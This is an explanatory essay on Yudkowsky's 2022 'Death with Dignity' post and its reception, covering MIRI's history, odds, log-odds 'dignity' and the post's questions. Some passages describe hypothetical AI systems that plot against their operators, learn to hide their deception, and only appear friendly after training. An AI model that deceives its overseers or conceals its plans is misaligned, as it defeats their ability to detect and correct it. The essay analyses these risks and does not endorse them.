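# MIRI's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 and how it was received

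## Who wrote the post, and how gloomy MIRI already was

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the internet forum LessWrong. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a small American nonprofit that he co-founded and that has studied the dangers of very capable AI for more than two decades. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to control such AI, and that everyone would die as a result. He asked readers to keep raising the odds of survival anyway, and to count each small gain as dignity. He used "death with dignity" to mean something closer to fighting to the end than to its usual sense of assisted dying for the terminally ill. Readers have argued since about whether the April Fools' date made the essay a joke, whether it discouraged the people working on the problem, and whether anyone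 with such beliefs ought to state them openly.

The forum's archive gives the time of posting as 00:43 Universal Time on 2 April, which was 5:43 p.m. on 1 April for Yudkowsky in California. LessWrong grew out of his essays on how to reason well. Its members, who include many AI risk researchers, post there, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. By 2025 the post had 546 comments and 354 points, a total that gives some votes more weight than others. It ranked about twenty-fifth by points among everything published on the forum in 2022. Only one of that year's fifty highest-scoring posts drew more comments, and Yudkowsky wrote that one too, two months later.

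### MIRI and its problem

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity want, even when it is more capable than they are.

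MIRI gave an example of the difficulty in 2014. Suppose programmers manage to give an AI the goal "maximize human happiness". The most efficient way to meet that goal, as written, might be to take over the world and keep every person on a heroin drip in a padded cell. The AI would know that nobody had wanted this, but its makers had programmed it to maximize happiness rather than to do what they wanted, and nobody knows how to specify the second goal. The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work.

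Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, a former software engineer, was MIRI's executive director when the post appeared. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, edited much of what the organization published about its views and did most of the explaining afterwards.

### Odds and the logistic success curve

Yudkowsky thinks about survival in odds rather than percentages, and the post makes little sense unless the reader knows the difference. Odds are the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, so a one-in-five chance is odds of 1 to 4. The logarithm of that ratio is the log odds. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the log odds, and with base-2 logarithms that amount is one unit, called a bit.

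His own example comes from MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote in November 2017. Amber has put money into a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. She asks Coral, a computer-security expert, to give the company's careless boss a few tips. Coral puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1. Very tactful advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0 per cent. The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance of success from 15 per cent to about 47 per cent.

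Plotting the chance of success against the log odds gives an S-shaped line called the logistic success curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Assuming that effort multiplies the odds, the same amount of effort raises the chance of success a lot in the middle of the curve and hardly at all at the ends.

Coral advises Amber to give up on what cannot be salvaged, and perhaps to find a better-run drone company. In 2022 Yudkowsky placed humanity on the same flat part of the curve but told people to keep working. The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because Amber could take her money elsewhere and humanity has no such alternative.

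### From 5 per cent to "largely failed"

People at MIRI had been giving pessimistic odds for years. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Soares, who did not yet run the institute, gave only a 5 per cent chance that anyone would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. The figure is the newspaper's paraphrase, and Bensinger, who later cited it, said it might not be exact. That October MIRI published clarifications to a Financial Times story, probably the same one, and did not correct the estimate.

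Those clarifications do show how different the situation looked then. MIRI counted the equivalent of about five full-time people in the world doing technical research on how to make a smarter-than-human, self-improving AI turn out well, including Soares and Yudkowsky. In a survey of the most-cited AI scientists, the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, and MIRI leaned towards later dates. So 5 per cent in 2014 was a forecast about a problem that seemed distant and that hardly anyone had tried to solve, and it could easily have risen as people tried.

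Soares put humanity's chances in double digits for a while after a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where some of the important people in the field struck him as cooperative and well informed. According to Bensinger, he lowered his estimate again when politics got worse and he decided that those people were less well informed than he had thought.

From 2013 to 2017, MIRI worked mainly on mathematical questions about what it means for a machine to reason and act. In 2017 it started a second, engineering-heavy line of work and planned to hire about ten more researchers in two years. By its December 2019 fundraiser, it had added eight, with a ninth on the way, and was asking donors for another million dollars to keep growing (MIRI, 2019).

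A year later the tone was very different. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) includes a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The aim had been to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on present-day machine learning, in which a computer adjusts an enormous number of internal settings, a little at a time, until the system performs well. The resulting system is very hard for anyone to understand. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, whether the problem was just too hard, or whether the theory was wrong.

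He did say why they stopped, and his reason leads fairly directly to the 2022 post. Alignment research has a deadline, because other people will build AGI whether or not anyone has learned to align it. On this view, work too slow to meet the deadline is not much better than work that makes no progress, and MIRI judged its own work too slow. It was no more hopeful about anybody else's. Its research leadership remained "quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals" it had seen, so its researchers had no obvious alternative to move to.

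MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), published nine days later, uses gentler wording, saying that MIRI had made less concrete progress than expected and was seeking "new angles of attack". But some researchers left, some tried to rescue parts of the old programme, and others looked for new directions. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, so money was not the problem. MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it had no settled plan to put to donors.

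Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory, so "failed" referred only to the research programme. MIRI also kept most of the research private by default, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had failed for reasons that applied to other approaches. They could learn little more than that the people most committed to the work had lost faith in it.

### "More dignity on the mainline"

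MIRI spent much of 2021 looking for new plans and arguing with researchers elsewhere. In early September Yudkowsky opened an online chat room to invited guests, who could question him anonymously, and on 11 November MIRI (2021) published the transcript as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. His first substantial answer already contains the central idea of the April post.

A guest asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were dictator. He replied that he didn't know, that the position looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a miracle and prepare for it, and that preparing probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events a person thinks most likely, which for Yudkowsky was that everybody dies.

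Yudkowsky used "miracle" to mean a surprise that makes the problem easier than his model had led him to expect, not divine intervention or an event with practically no chance of happening. In its index to that autumn's discussions, MIRI called the word his "hyperbolic term" for this and added that no single miracle seemed likely enough to plan around. That is why he paired it with dignity. If the surprise could come from anywhere, it makes sense to prepare in ways that would help in many cases: teams able to run large AI experiments without publishing them, more secrecy about results generally, and more exceptional researchers with ideas of their own. These preparations also make the expected defeat a little less shameful.

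Asked whether the trouble was technical or political, Yudkowsky said technical. Suppose a handful of careful groups agreed to go slowly. Somebody else would still build AGI three months or two years after them, and in that time the careful groups could not learn to align a system powerful enough to stop the next one. A guest objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination on a very large scale. Yudkowsky more or less accepted the description, but he thought a world united enough to stop was so far out of reach that, for practical purposes, the problem was technical. He also doubted that frightening the public would help. It might buy a delay with nothing to use the delay for, or push governments into a race of their own. (MIRI has since changed its mind about public campaigning.)

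In a preface to the same transcript, Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85 per cent. That was unremarkable next to the 2014 survey, whose median reply had been 90 per cent by that year. But he also wrote that the only obstacles people could still name were "intangibles", and that he would not be all that shocked to hear that some group was on the brink of AGI. That news might come in two years or in 20.

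At the prompting of Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky warned that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't attempt it. He therefore limited his own pessimism to what would happen once the technology had spread beyond the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the main AI companies. He thought some of those people would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He published this warning five months before the post, whose critics would make a version of the same complaint.

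MIRI's *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021) followed on 15 November, the first in a long series of chat logs that Bensinger edited and posted as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. In these logs, well-informed people who had heard Yudkowsky's case at length still did not share his odds. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected AI to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research while staying fairly narrow, and had some optimism about training it on limited tasks with human feedback. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, expected AI's powers to grow steadily and predictably over decades, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump that would catch people unprepared.

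Dignity comes up repeatedly in these exchanges, and an unsigned compilation, *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, collects passages from six MIRI pages published between November 2021 and March 2022. The most detailed comes from a discussion with Soares and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that plots openly against its operators until it works out that it should hide. In a very dignified scenario, the operators would have tools good enough to catch it planning to manipulate them. In the outcome he thought most likely, they congratulate themselves that their latest fix has worked. He then listed less dignified ways to die. One is to train the system on the test cases that developers normally hold back to check it after training. It is worse to see bad behaviour in the test and carry on anyway, and worse still to have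 no such test because nobody thought of one.

In passages like this, "dignity" means how competently people behave on the way to a disaster they do not prevent. Yudkowsky had not yet given it a unit of measurement. Anyone who had kept up with the logs would have recognised the phrase in April, but the logs are long and raw, and many of the post's readers had not kept up with them.

The last of them, MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), came out on 2 March, thirty days before the post. In it, Yudkowsky began to sketch how an AI project might go wrong, then asked whether to describe a version where "we die with an unrealistic amount of dignity" or a realistic one where everything happens much faster. He assumed the first was wanted.

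## What the post argues, step by step

Yudkowsky began with his conclusion that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". He then went through the people readers might have been counting on. His own institute, MIRI, had not solved alignment "and at least knows that it didn't". He wrote that Christiano's schemes were too complicated to have any chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. Chris Olah, who studies how trained AI systems work internally, might get far enough to let somebody give a very speculative warning.

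Yudkowsky imagined how people would receive that warning. A system at DeepMind has been training for 20 days, and someone using Olah's methods suspects it may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do. Nobody knows, because people can notice that a system might want to kill them without knowing how to build one that won't. The managers keep the project going because they can't be sure the system really intends to deceive them, other companies are close behind, and they think nothing would help anyway if the pessimists are right. Before long the warning sign disappears. Yudkowsky did not explain why, but he presumably meant that further work on the system would remove the sign without removing the plan to deceive.

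Each of the managers' reasons sounds sensible enough on its own, which makes the scene fairly believable. The last one also closely resembles a habit Yudkowsky attacks later in the post, ignoring a possibility because it would mean everyone is dead.

Yudkowsky gave only one technical argument for the forecast. He wrote that if developers reward a system for looking friendly, they will not get a system that wants to be friendly and keeps wanting it after its abilities have grown beyond anything it encountered in training. He published the rest of his case two months later, as a long list of reasons to expect failure. One reader who had already seen a draft of that list upvoted the April post, but called it a rant and found it opaque and confusing compared with the draft.

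Yudkowsky thought, as he had the previous autumn, that persuading the more careful companies wouldn't be enough. This time he named Facebook's AI laboratory as the one that would destroy the world instead, perhaps a year later.

Yudkowsky defended MIRI for having tried. He argued that nobody could know the problem was too hard until somebody made a serious attempt, and that it would have been much sadder to die without finding out. He saw the alternative as picking "easy irrelevant fake problems" and making a show of progress on them. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, complained in the comments that MIRI had concentrated on logic and mostly ignored learning theory, the mathematics of how machines learn from data. Yudkowsky disputed this, saying MIRI had looked "under some street lights where the light was better", meaning that it chose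 problems where even inexperienced researchers could recognise a wrong answer. That is a reasonable way to train people, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that MIRI went straight for the hard problems while everyone else avoided them.

### Changing the goal from survival to dignity

Few people can stay enthusiastic about doubling a chance of survival that will still round to zero. Yudkowsky therefore suggested, mainly for the emotional effect, that people instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it would have without them.

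He explained this by comparing versions of a disaster in which everybody dies. In the least dignified, nobody notices the danger beforehand. It is a little better if somebody tries to adapt Olah's methods to the newest system but fails because the numbers are in a slightly different format and there is no time to start again. It is better still if the managers hear a proper warning and go ahead for reasons that seem good to them. In the most dignified versions, DeepMind and Anthropic actually stop, or a company tries an alignment scheme that the last sane people give a 0.1 per cent chance of working instead of zero.

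*MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a short summary on the forum, explains more clearly why anyone would want to change goals. People who care a great deal about survival, but think nothing they do gives it a decent chance, often do nothing. They lie in bed depressed, or spend a big technology salary on short-term pleasures. Ideally they would change their psychology and do whatever has the best chance, however small, but people are very bad at this. They could convince themselves that survival is likely, but beliefs are connected, so one comfortable falsehood about AI soon leads to poor predictions and silly decisions. Or they could change their goal to dignity. The drawback is that aiming at dignity is a bit like aiming to have tried, but it should distort their decisions less than false hope would.

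Yudkowsky admitted that pursuing dignity was partly a way of pursuing survival. If some part of his model turned out to be wrong in humanity's favour, people could take advantage of it only if they had already been doing things well, so enough dignity might mean that nobody dies. He then told readers not to get their hopes up. He compared the situation to rocketry, where being badly wrong usually makes the rocket explode sooner than you feared and in a way you hadn't foreseen, rather than letting it reach its destination on half the fuel.

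Yudkowsky defines dignity in terms of humanity's odds of survival, so aiming for it hardly changes what anyone should do. It changes how the work feels, and only people who think survival very unlikely need the goal of dignity. Someone who gives humanity an even chance can simply work for survival.

### Q1: carrying on, with some rest

The rest of the post is an imaginary interview. Yudkowsky numbers the questions Q1 to Q6, and the questioner often argues back under the same number.

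Q1 is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky replies, "Don't be ridiculous," and explains that giving up would not raise the odds of survival. He adds that he would regret the death of his planet and does not intend to pretend otherwise.

But he was now taking some time off and "trying a little less hard". He had fought hardest when survival looked roughly as likely as not, and he said he had "borrowed against my future" to do it and partly burned himself out. He didn't regret this. He had always known he couldn't keep it up, and had chosen the period when effort seemed likely to make the most difference.

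The logistic success curve supports Yudkowsky's choice to rest, since it is steepest around an even chance. But doubling the odds earns the same dignity anywhere on the curve. Yudkowsky used actual probabilities to explain why he could rest and dignity to explain why he should carry on. The two are compatible if dignity is mostly meant to motivate people, but someone who took the measure literally would have no reason to ease off as the situation got worse. Saving some strength for the moments when it matters most is good advice whatever the odds.

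### Q2: why not assume that a clever scheme will work?

In Q2 the questioner has a plan for saving the world and asks why they shouldn't act as if it will succeed, despite strong arguments that it can't work. The questioner reasons that if those arguments are right, everyone is dead anyway.

Yudkowsky first appealed to dignity, arguing that a person who reasons this way has escaped from an unpleasant world into an imaginary one that is easier to save. The questioner then restated the idea in terms of expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If humanity has a future only in the worlds where the plan works, the questioner argued, only those worlds affect the sum.

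The questioner is partly right, because it makes sense to choose between actions by concentrating on the cases where the choice matters, even if they are unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the questioner had picked the wrong cases. He thought that in most of the worlds where humanity survives, people face the facts and improve their poor chances where they can, rather than succeeding with a favourite long shot. As a result, they have the resources and good sense to use a miracle, in his sense of the word, when one happens.

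An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of survival. One clever scheme accounts for a twentieth of that chance, and surprises nobody has thought of account for the rest. One group puts everything into the scheme and doubles its chance of working, which adds 0.05 percentage points. Another group builds things that would help after almost any lucky surprise, such as careful research teams and a reputation for telling the truth. This improves humanity's chances in every case by a tenth, which adds 0.1 points, twice as much as the first group added.

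If the scheme accounted for half of humanity's chance, however, doubling it would add 0.5 points and the believers would be right. The argument depends on whether luck is more likely to come from one direction or from many. Yudkowsky said it was more likely to come from many. He offered no evidence, though this seems a fair guess about a technology nobody had built. The comparison also gives the same result if humanity's overall chance is 20 per cent, so readers can accept this part of Q2 without accepting his forecast.

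One reader gave an example of each kind of plan. A bad plan would be to start a third world war because this might leave a 2 per cent chance of aligning AI. A good one would be to help elect a president who thinks clearly about such risks. This wouldn't solve anything directly, but if scientists later found something important, a letter to the president like the one Einstein sent Roosevelt about the atomic bomb would be more likely to work.

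### How comfortable assumptions add up

Yudkowsky also had a more practical objection, that people who make one convenient assumption go on to make more. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it's true, and assume that it's false.

A researcher might have a plan that works only if AGI is decades away, give this a 20 per cent chance, and decide to assume it. The plan might also need the leading companies to cooperate, present training methods to produce honest systems, clear warning signs to appear before anything dangerous does, and governments to act on those signs. If each of these has a 20 per cent chance even if all the earlier ones hold, the researcher is planning for 4 per cent of possible futures after two assumptions and 0.8 per cent after three. Although no single assumption looked crazy, all five together leave the researcher planning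 for 0.032 per cent of possible futures, or one in 3,125.

The figure depends heavily on how the assumptions are related. If governments tend to act on warnings in the same futures where companies cooperate, one assumption holding makes the next more likely. With a 20 per cent chance for the first assumption and 60 per cent for each of the other four, the plan covers about 2.6 per cent of futures, roughly eighty times the earlier figure. The same multiplication can make doom look unlikely. Someone who divides the case for catastrophe into five steps and gives each an 80 per cent chance gets only 33 per cent overall. In both cases the hard part is judging how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened.

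Yudkowsky wrote that if expected utility ever justified staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make "exactly one of them, ever". This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't follow from expected utility, which sets no limit on the number of assumptions in a plan. As long as their combined probability is counted honestly, a plan with a 0.032 per cent chance could still be the best one available. Yudkowsky complained that people who reason like this don't keep track of the combined probability, or even notice how many such assumptions they have made.

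Planning for something is also different from believing it. A researcher can spend a year on a method that works only if AGI is decades away, while still giving that delay a 20 per cent chance, and can drop the method if the evidence changes. But a researcher who has decided to believe in the delay will probably misread the evidence. Bensinger read Q2 in much the same way. He took it to favour ideas that would work in many different circumstances or, failing that, ideas that need only one miracle, preferably a fairly likely one, which still leaves plenty of room for long shots.

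Very high stakes make the mistake tempting. One reader compared it to deciding early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. The prospects get worse every year, but the benefits seem too great to give up, so the plans get stranger. Someone less attached to the original idea might have invented a flying car instead.

### Why 40 per cent might mean zero

In Q2, Yudkowsky wrote that if something in a complicated and untested field seems to have a 40 per cent chance of working, its real chance is 0 per cent. He added that even a scheme that "totally definitely seems like it should work", including to him, might have about a 50 per cent chance.

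The two figures are roughly consistent if a scheme's real odds are always its apparent odds divided by 66. A scheme that looks 98.5 per cent certain has apparent odds of about 66 to 1, so its real chance is about 50 per cent. A scheme that looks 40 per cent likely has apparent odds of 2 to 3, so its real odds are 1 to 99. That is a 1 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky rounds chances of that size to zero.

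So the rule is consistent, but it could still be wrong. If the right number were 6 instead of 66, the 40 per cent scheme would still have a 10 per cent chance, which would be well worth pursuing when the alternative is extinction. Yudkowsky gave reasons for expecting some reduction. Nobody has built AGI before, the target is small, some forces work against the designers, and the designers can't fully test for the worst dangers before they meet them. He called the field "Murphy-cursed", after the saying that whatever can go wrong will, and compared it to rocket prototypes and computer security. These are good reasons to lower first estimates, but they don't establish by how much, and Yudkowsky offered the figures as experience, without deriving them.

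Much of the answer depends on whether people can try again. Ten separate attempts with a 5 per cent chance each give about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will work, so 40 per cent may be the right estimate for a rocket programme but far too high for its first launch. In the comments, Yudkowsky discussed a world like the film *Groundhog Day*, in which a failure resets time and people remember what went wrong. He said that he, Soares or Christiano could obviously solve alignment there: "It's not that hard." A single restart, though, probably wouldn't be enough. His low estimates for particular schemes therefore depend heavily on his belief that the first serious failure kills everyone. People who expect to learn from smaller failures first have good reason to give those schemes better odds.

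The rule also applies only to a first impression. Someone who has already allowed for unforeseen trouble and still estimates 40 per cent shouldn't apply it again, because repeating the adjustment would push every estimate to zero.

It is harder to say whether unfamiliarity should make Yudkowsky less sure of his own forecast. His exploding rocket analogy is a good answer to the question of whether a particular design will work. But humanity might survive for reasons unrelated to anyone's design, such as governments stopping the race in time, and the analogy doesn't help us estimate how likely that is.

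Yudkowsky ended Q2 by arguing that desperate schemes usually do harm. The people who invent them often answer every criticism by saying that otherwise we're all doomed. These schemes also take money and talent from work that makes sense in the world as it is.

Several readers thought this was the most valuable part of the post. One had recently argued about the same thing at a meeting in Paris and said Yudkowsky had described the frustration exactly. Another felt that no longer having to believe a plan would work was like "falling out of an illusion and noticing your feet on the ground". A third, who started a separate discussion about how to die with more dignity, thought the criticism of convenient assumptions was one of the post's main points. Christiano's agreement is more striking, because Yudkowsky had just dismissed his work. Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims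 and disliked most of its wording, but he agreed that people who say "if there's a chance, it has to be this" often doom themselves at the start. These few comments can't show how most readers felt, but Christiano's shows that someone can reject the post's forecast and still accept its advice.

A computer-science student at MIT missed this point, reasoning that if Yudkowsky was right then the work was hopeless, so the only hope was that he was wrong and the problem was easy or a bit ridiculous. Christiano replied that assuming the problem away was an extreme case of the behaviour Yudkowsky was criticising. Bensinger added that a low chance of success is not the same as no chance.

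### Q3: no public panic

In Q3, Yudkowsky considers whether people should run through the streets wailing, and says no. Anyone who needs to have a breakdown, he says, should have it in a bedroom or with a trusted friend. He argues that public hysteria makes other people associate the belief with those who can't control themselves, and that if an unexpected hope appeared, the people trying to use it would find it harder to get a hearing.

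This was advice about behaviour. He did not want anyone to hide the forecast, and elsewhere in the post he argued for speaking plainly. The advice does not depend on the odds being terrible, and if anything it matters more when they are better, because somebody is then more likely to need the public's trust.

### Q4: desperate people and moral rules

The questioner in Q4 wants to lie to the public to keep it calm, and justifies this with a calculation. Yudkowsky defends honesty at some length. He also tells the questioner never to reason with expected utilities again, and uses the example of a bank robbery to explain why.

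Suppose you ask people whether they should rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Some will immediately think about the chance of getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, and what would happen to a society where everyone did this whenever the cause seemed good. They count all of these as consequences of the robbery, so they think a person who judges actions by their consequences shouldn't rob the bank. Others count only the benefit to the poor. They may have the same worries, but they treat them as objections to judging by consequences at all. Yudkowsky thought this second group should give up formal calculation and trust their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour. Otherwise, he thought, they would end up like film villains whose grand plans the audience can see will fail.

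The questioner then points out that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, already know they shouldn't rob banks. Yudkowsky replies that knowing this one rule isn't enough. He says the people he trusts would work out the answer even if someone changed the details, and that the questioner has just failed to do so by proposing to lie.

One reader distrusted this way of arguing. The reader's worry was that people who dislike breaking moral rules, but don't want to admit it, can cite unintended consequences instead, and that it is easy to stop looking for further effects once you have reached the conclusion you wanted. That is a fair criticism. An honest calculation might sometimes favour breaking a rule, and the bank example doesn't show otherwise.

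Yudkowsky mentioned a better reason for caution only briefly. A desperate person who searches through many schemes may end up choosing the one whose flaws they are least able to see. Suppose only one of a thousand schemes would work, and a person with excellent judgement recognises it and rejects 99 per cent of the bad ones. About ten bad schemes still get through, so any scheme that passes has only about one chance in eleven of being the good one. Those are very poor odds if acting on the scheme means doing something terrible. This holds whether or not humanity is likely to survive.

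The best-known line in Q4 depends much more on the forecast. Yudkowsky allowed that there might be an argument about breaking one's ethics if it would really save the world, but he did not think it would. He asked, "Even if you have a price, should you be that cheap?" and wrote a little later, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." The point is good if a terrible act has almost no chance of working, but it doesn't help somebody who thinks the act has a 30 per cent chance.

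A reader tested this in the comments by asking about Hail Mary strategies, named after the long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game. The reader suggested options such as stopping the supply of computer chips indefinitely or setting computing back a few years to buy time for a miracle. Yudkowsky asked how likely they were to work. When the reader conceded that the odds were low, he summed up the plan as doing the bad thing and then almost certainly dying anyway. He was much friendlier to a proposal to make human researchers more intelligent, which he favoured starting even though he doubted there was time for it. He did not object to long shots as such, and had already said he preferred the kind that "don't explode when the passes fail".

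Others have since used these answers to restrain people who agree with Yudkowsky. When he later argued that governments should be prepared to attack a rogue data centre, a commenter who supported the policy referred readers to the post. The commenter warned that an international treaty backed by force did not make every extreme-sounding idea acceptable.

Yudkowsky described himself as a relatively safe person to be near while the world was ending. He chose the word "relatively" carefully, because someone with no idea what was coming would be safer still. Some of his admirers might not be safe at all, and he said he had failed to teach them what he knew. He did not promise to be nice, but he mostly expected to "end up playing nice" because no other option would be worth taking. If he ever came to think another option was worth taking, only his distrust of clever arguments for doing wrong would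 stop him.

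## Measuring dignity in log odds

Just before the numbered questions begin, an imaginary reader asks what units dignity comes in. Yudkowsky replies that the units are, obviously, humanity's log odds of survival. He is partly joking, but the answer amounts to an exact definition:

dignity gained, in bits = log₂ (new odds of survival ÷ old odds of survival)

A project that doubles the odds therefore earns one bit, one that quadruples them earns two, and one that halves them costs a bit.

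Suppose humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of survival, or odds of 1 to 999. A project that adds one bit doubles the odds to 2 to 999, a chance of about 0.2 per cent. If humanity starts from an even chance, a project that adds one bit raises the odds to 2 to 1, a chance of 66.7 per cent. The second project adds nearly 17 percentage points and the first adds 0.1, but both earn the same dignity.

Ten gains of one bit each are enough to turn a 0.1 per cent chance into roughly an even one:

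| Bits gained | Odds of survival | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 256 to 999 | 20.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 12 | 4,096 to 999 | 80.4% |

Measuring dignity in log odds explains Yudkowsky's line about a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds one bit of dignity, even though both figures round to zero. The zero must be rounded, because doubling a chance of exactly zero achieves nothing. The post doesn't give the unrounded figure, which makes a large difference to the number of bits humanity needs. Reaching an even chance takes about ten bits from one in a thousand and about thirty from one in a billion.

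It is harder to say who earned the bits, because Yudkowsky counts what would not have happened otherwise. If two teams independently find the same fix, neither made a difference, since the other would have found it anyway. If the fix needs both teams, each can claim the whole bit. Individual scores therefore needn't add up to humanity's. Yudkowsky also says anyone who earns humanity one dignity point personally dies with a hundred. He doesn't explain the exchange rate, which is clearly meant to encourage people.

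Readers later disagreed about how well the unit fits the ordinary meaning of "dignity". One pointed out that some patients refuse resuscitation because they want to die on their own terms, which does not maximize their odds of survival. Another replied that dignity means behaving in a way that deserves respect, and that Yudkowsky was making a claim about what such behaviour is for a civilization. On that reading, the formula needn't apply to a hospital patient.

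### Averaging bits can lower the chance of survival

When people know what chance of survival each project would leave humanity with, they will rank the projects the same way in bits as in percentages. Log odds rise whenever the chance of survival rises, so the project that leaves the better chance also earns more dignity. The two measures can give different rankings when the results are uncertain.

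One commenter showed this with a lottery. Suppose a coin toss gives humanity a 0.1 per cent chance of survival on heads and 1 per cent on tails. The overall chance is 0.55 per cent, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5 per cent. But someone who wants the highest average log odds would choose the guaranteed 0.5 per cent, making extinction slightly more likely. The odds against survival are 999 to 1 on heads and 99 to 1 on tails. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the square root of 999 times 99, which gives odds of about 314 to 1, or a survival chance of roughly 0.32 per cent.

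The commenter called such a goal incoherent because the lottery's value depends on when you do the averaging. The lottery wins if you work out the overall chance of survival and then convert it to log odds, but loses if you convert the two results first and then average them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of choice under risk, set out conditions for consistent preferences that rule out this dependence. If survival and extinction are the only outcomes, a person who meets those conditions compares options only by their overall chance of survival.

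Maximizing average log odds could also lead people to avoid learning things. Suppose nobody can affect the coin in the example, but someone can look at how it landed. Looking leaves humanity's average chance at 0.55 per cent but lowers the average log odds by 0.8 bits. To make up for this, people would have to use the knowledge to improve the odds by about three-quarters, whichever way the coin had landed. This would be a strange result, because the post tells readers to keep seeking the truth until the end.

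Maximizing average log odds makes people too cautious when survival is unlikely, but too willing to gamble when its chance is above 50 per cent. For example, someone following this rule would give up a fixed 99.5 per cent chance of survival for a coin flip between 99 and 99.9 per cent, although the coin flip gives an overall chance of only 99.45 per cent.

The mistake can be much larger when people are unsure how bad the situation is. An anonymous commenter pointed out that it often makes sense to choose actions that would help if your model is wrong and humanity is near the middle of the curve, because the same effort achieves more there. Counting bits removes this reason for choosing them. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 per cent, and otherwise think it is 50 per cent. One project would gain a bit only if the gloomy view is right, and another only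 if the hopeful view is right. The first gains an average of 0.9 bits and the second 0.1. But the second raises the overall chance of survival by about 1.7 percentage points, more than eighteen times the 0.09 points added by the first.

None of this is a problem for bits as a unit. As the commenter Vaniver pointed out, people can measure their wealth in dollars without valuing every extra dollar equally. People will rank these projects correctly if they work out the overall chance of survival first and then convert it to bits. The post gave a unit but didn't say when to take averages, so the objection applies to one way of using the definition. That use is natural, though, for readers who have just been told to aim for dignity rather than survival.

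### Yudkowsky's reply: betting part of a bankroll

Yudkowsky answered that people should play for absolute probability in the long term and use log odds to guide short-term choices. He compared this to a gambler who bets only a fraction of a bankroll. Suppose a bet has a 51 per cent chance of doubling your money and a 49 per cent chance of taking all of it. You gain 2 per cent on average, so you would take the bet if you cared only about your average wealth. But after ten such bets, you would have about a 0.12 per cent chance of having any money left. Yudkowsky argued that you shouldn't take the bet if you expect more chances to bet later.

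The usual solution is Kelly betting, which means choosing the stake that maximizes the average logarithm of your wealth. For this bet, that stake is 2 per cent of your money. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of essays on the forum, treats Kelly betting as one of several useful methods that maximize an average logarithm.

Yudkowsky said that playing for log odds makes sense under similar conditions: you expect more opportunities to multiply the odds, you don't expect later ones that simply add to the probability, and further gains eventually become worth less if things go well enough. Survival meets the last condition automatically, because its probability can't exceed 100 per cent.

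An invented example shows why the number of opportunities matters. Humanity starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of survival, and at each opportunity people can either double the odds for certain or toss a coin that multiplies the odds by five on heads and makes extinction certain on tails. If there is only one opportunity, they should toss the coin, which gives a 0.25 per cent chance of survival instead of 0.2. If there are ten, doubling every time gives 50.6 per cent, while tossing every time gives less than 0.1 per cent because all ten coins must land heads. Someone counting bits would never toss, since certain extinction loses infinitely many bits, so they would make the better choice with ten opportunities but not with one.

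With three opportunities it is bad advice, because tossing every time gives a 1.4 per cent chance of survival and doubling every time gives 0.8 per cent. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who predicts in the post that people will find "a handful of projects" worth a few more bits, receive more bad news, and then die. If he is right, humanity may never get enough opportunities for the argument about bankrolls to apply.

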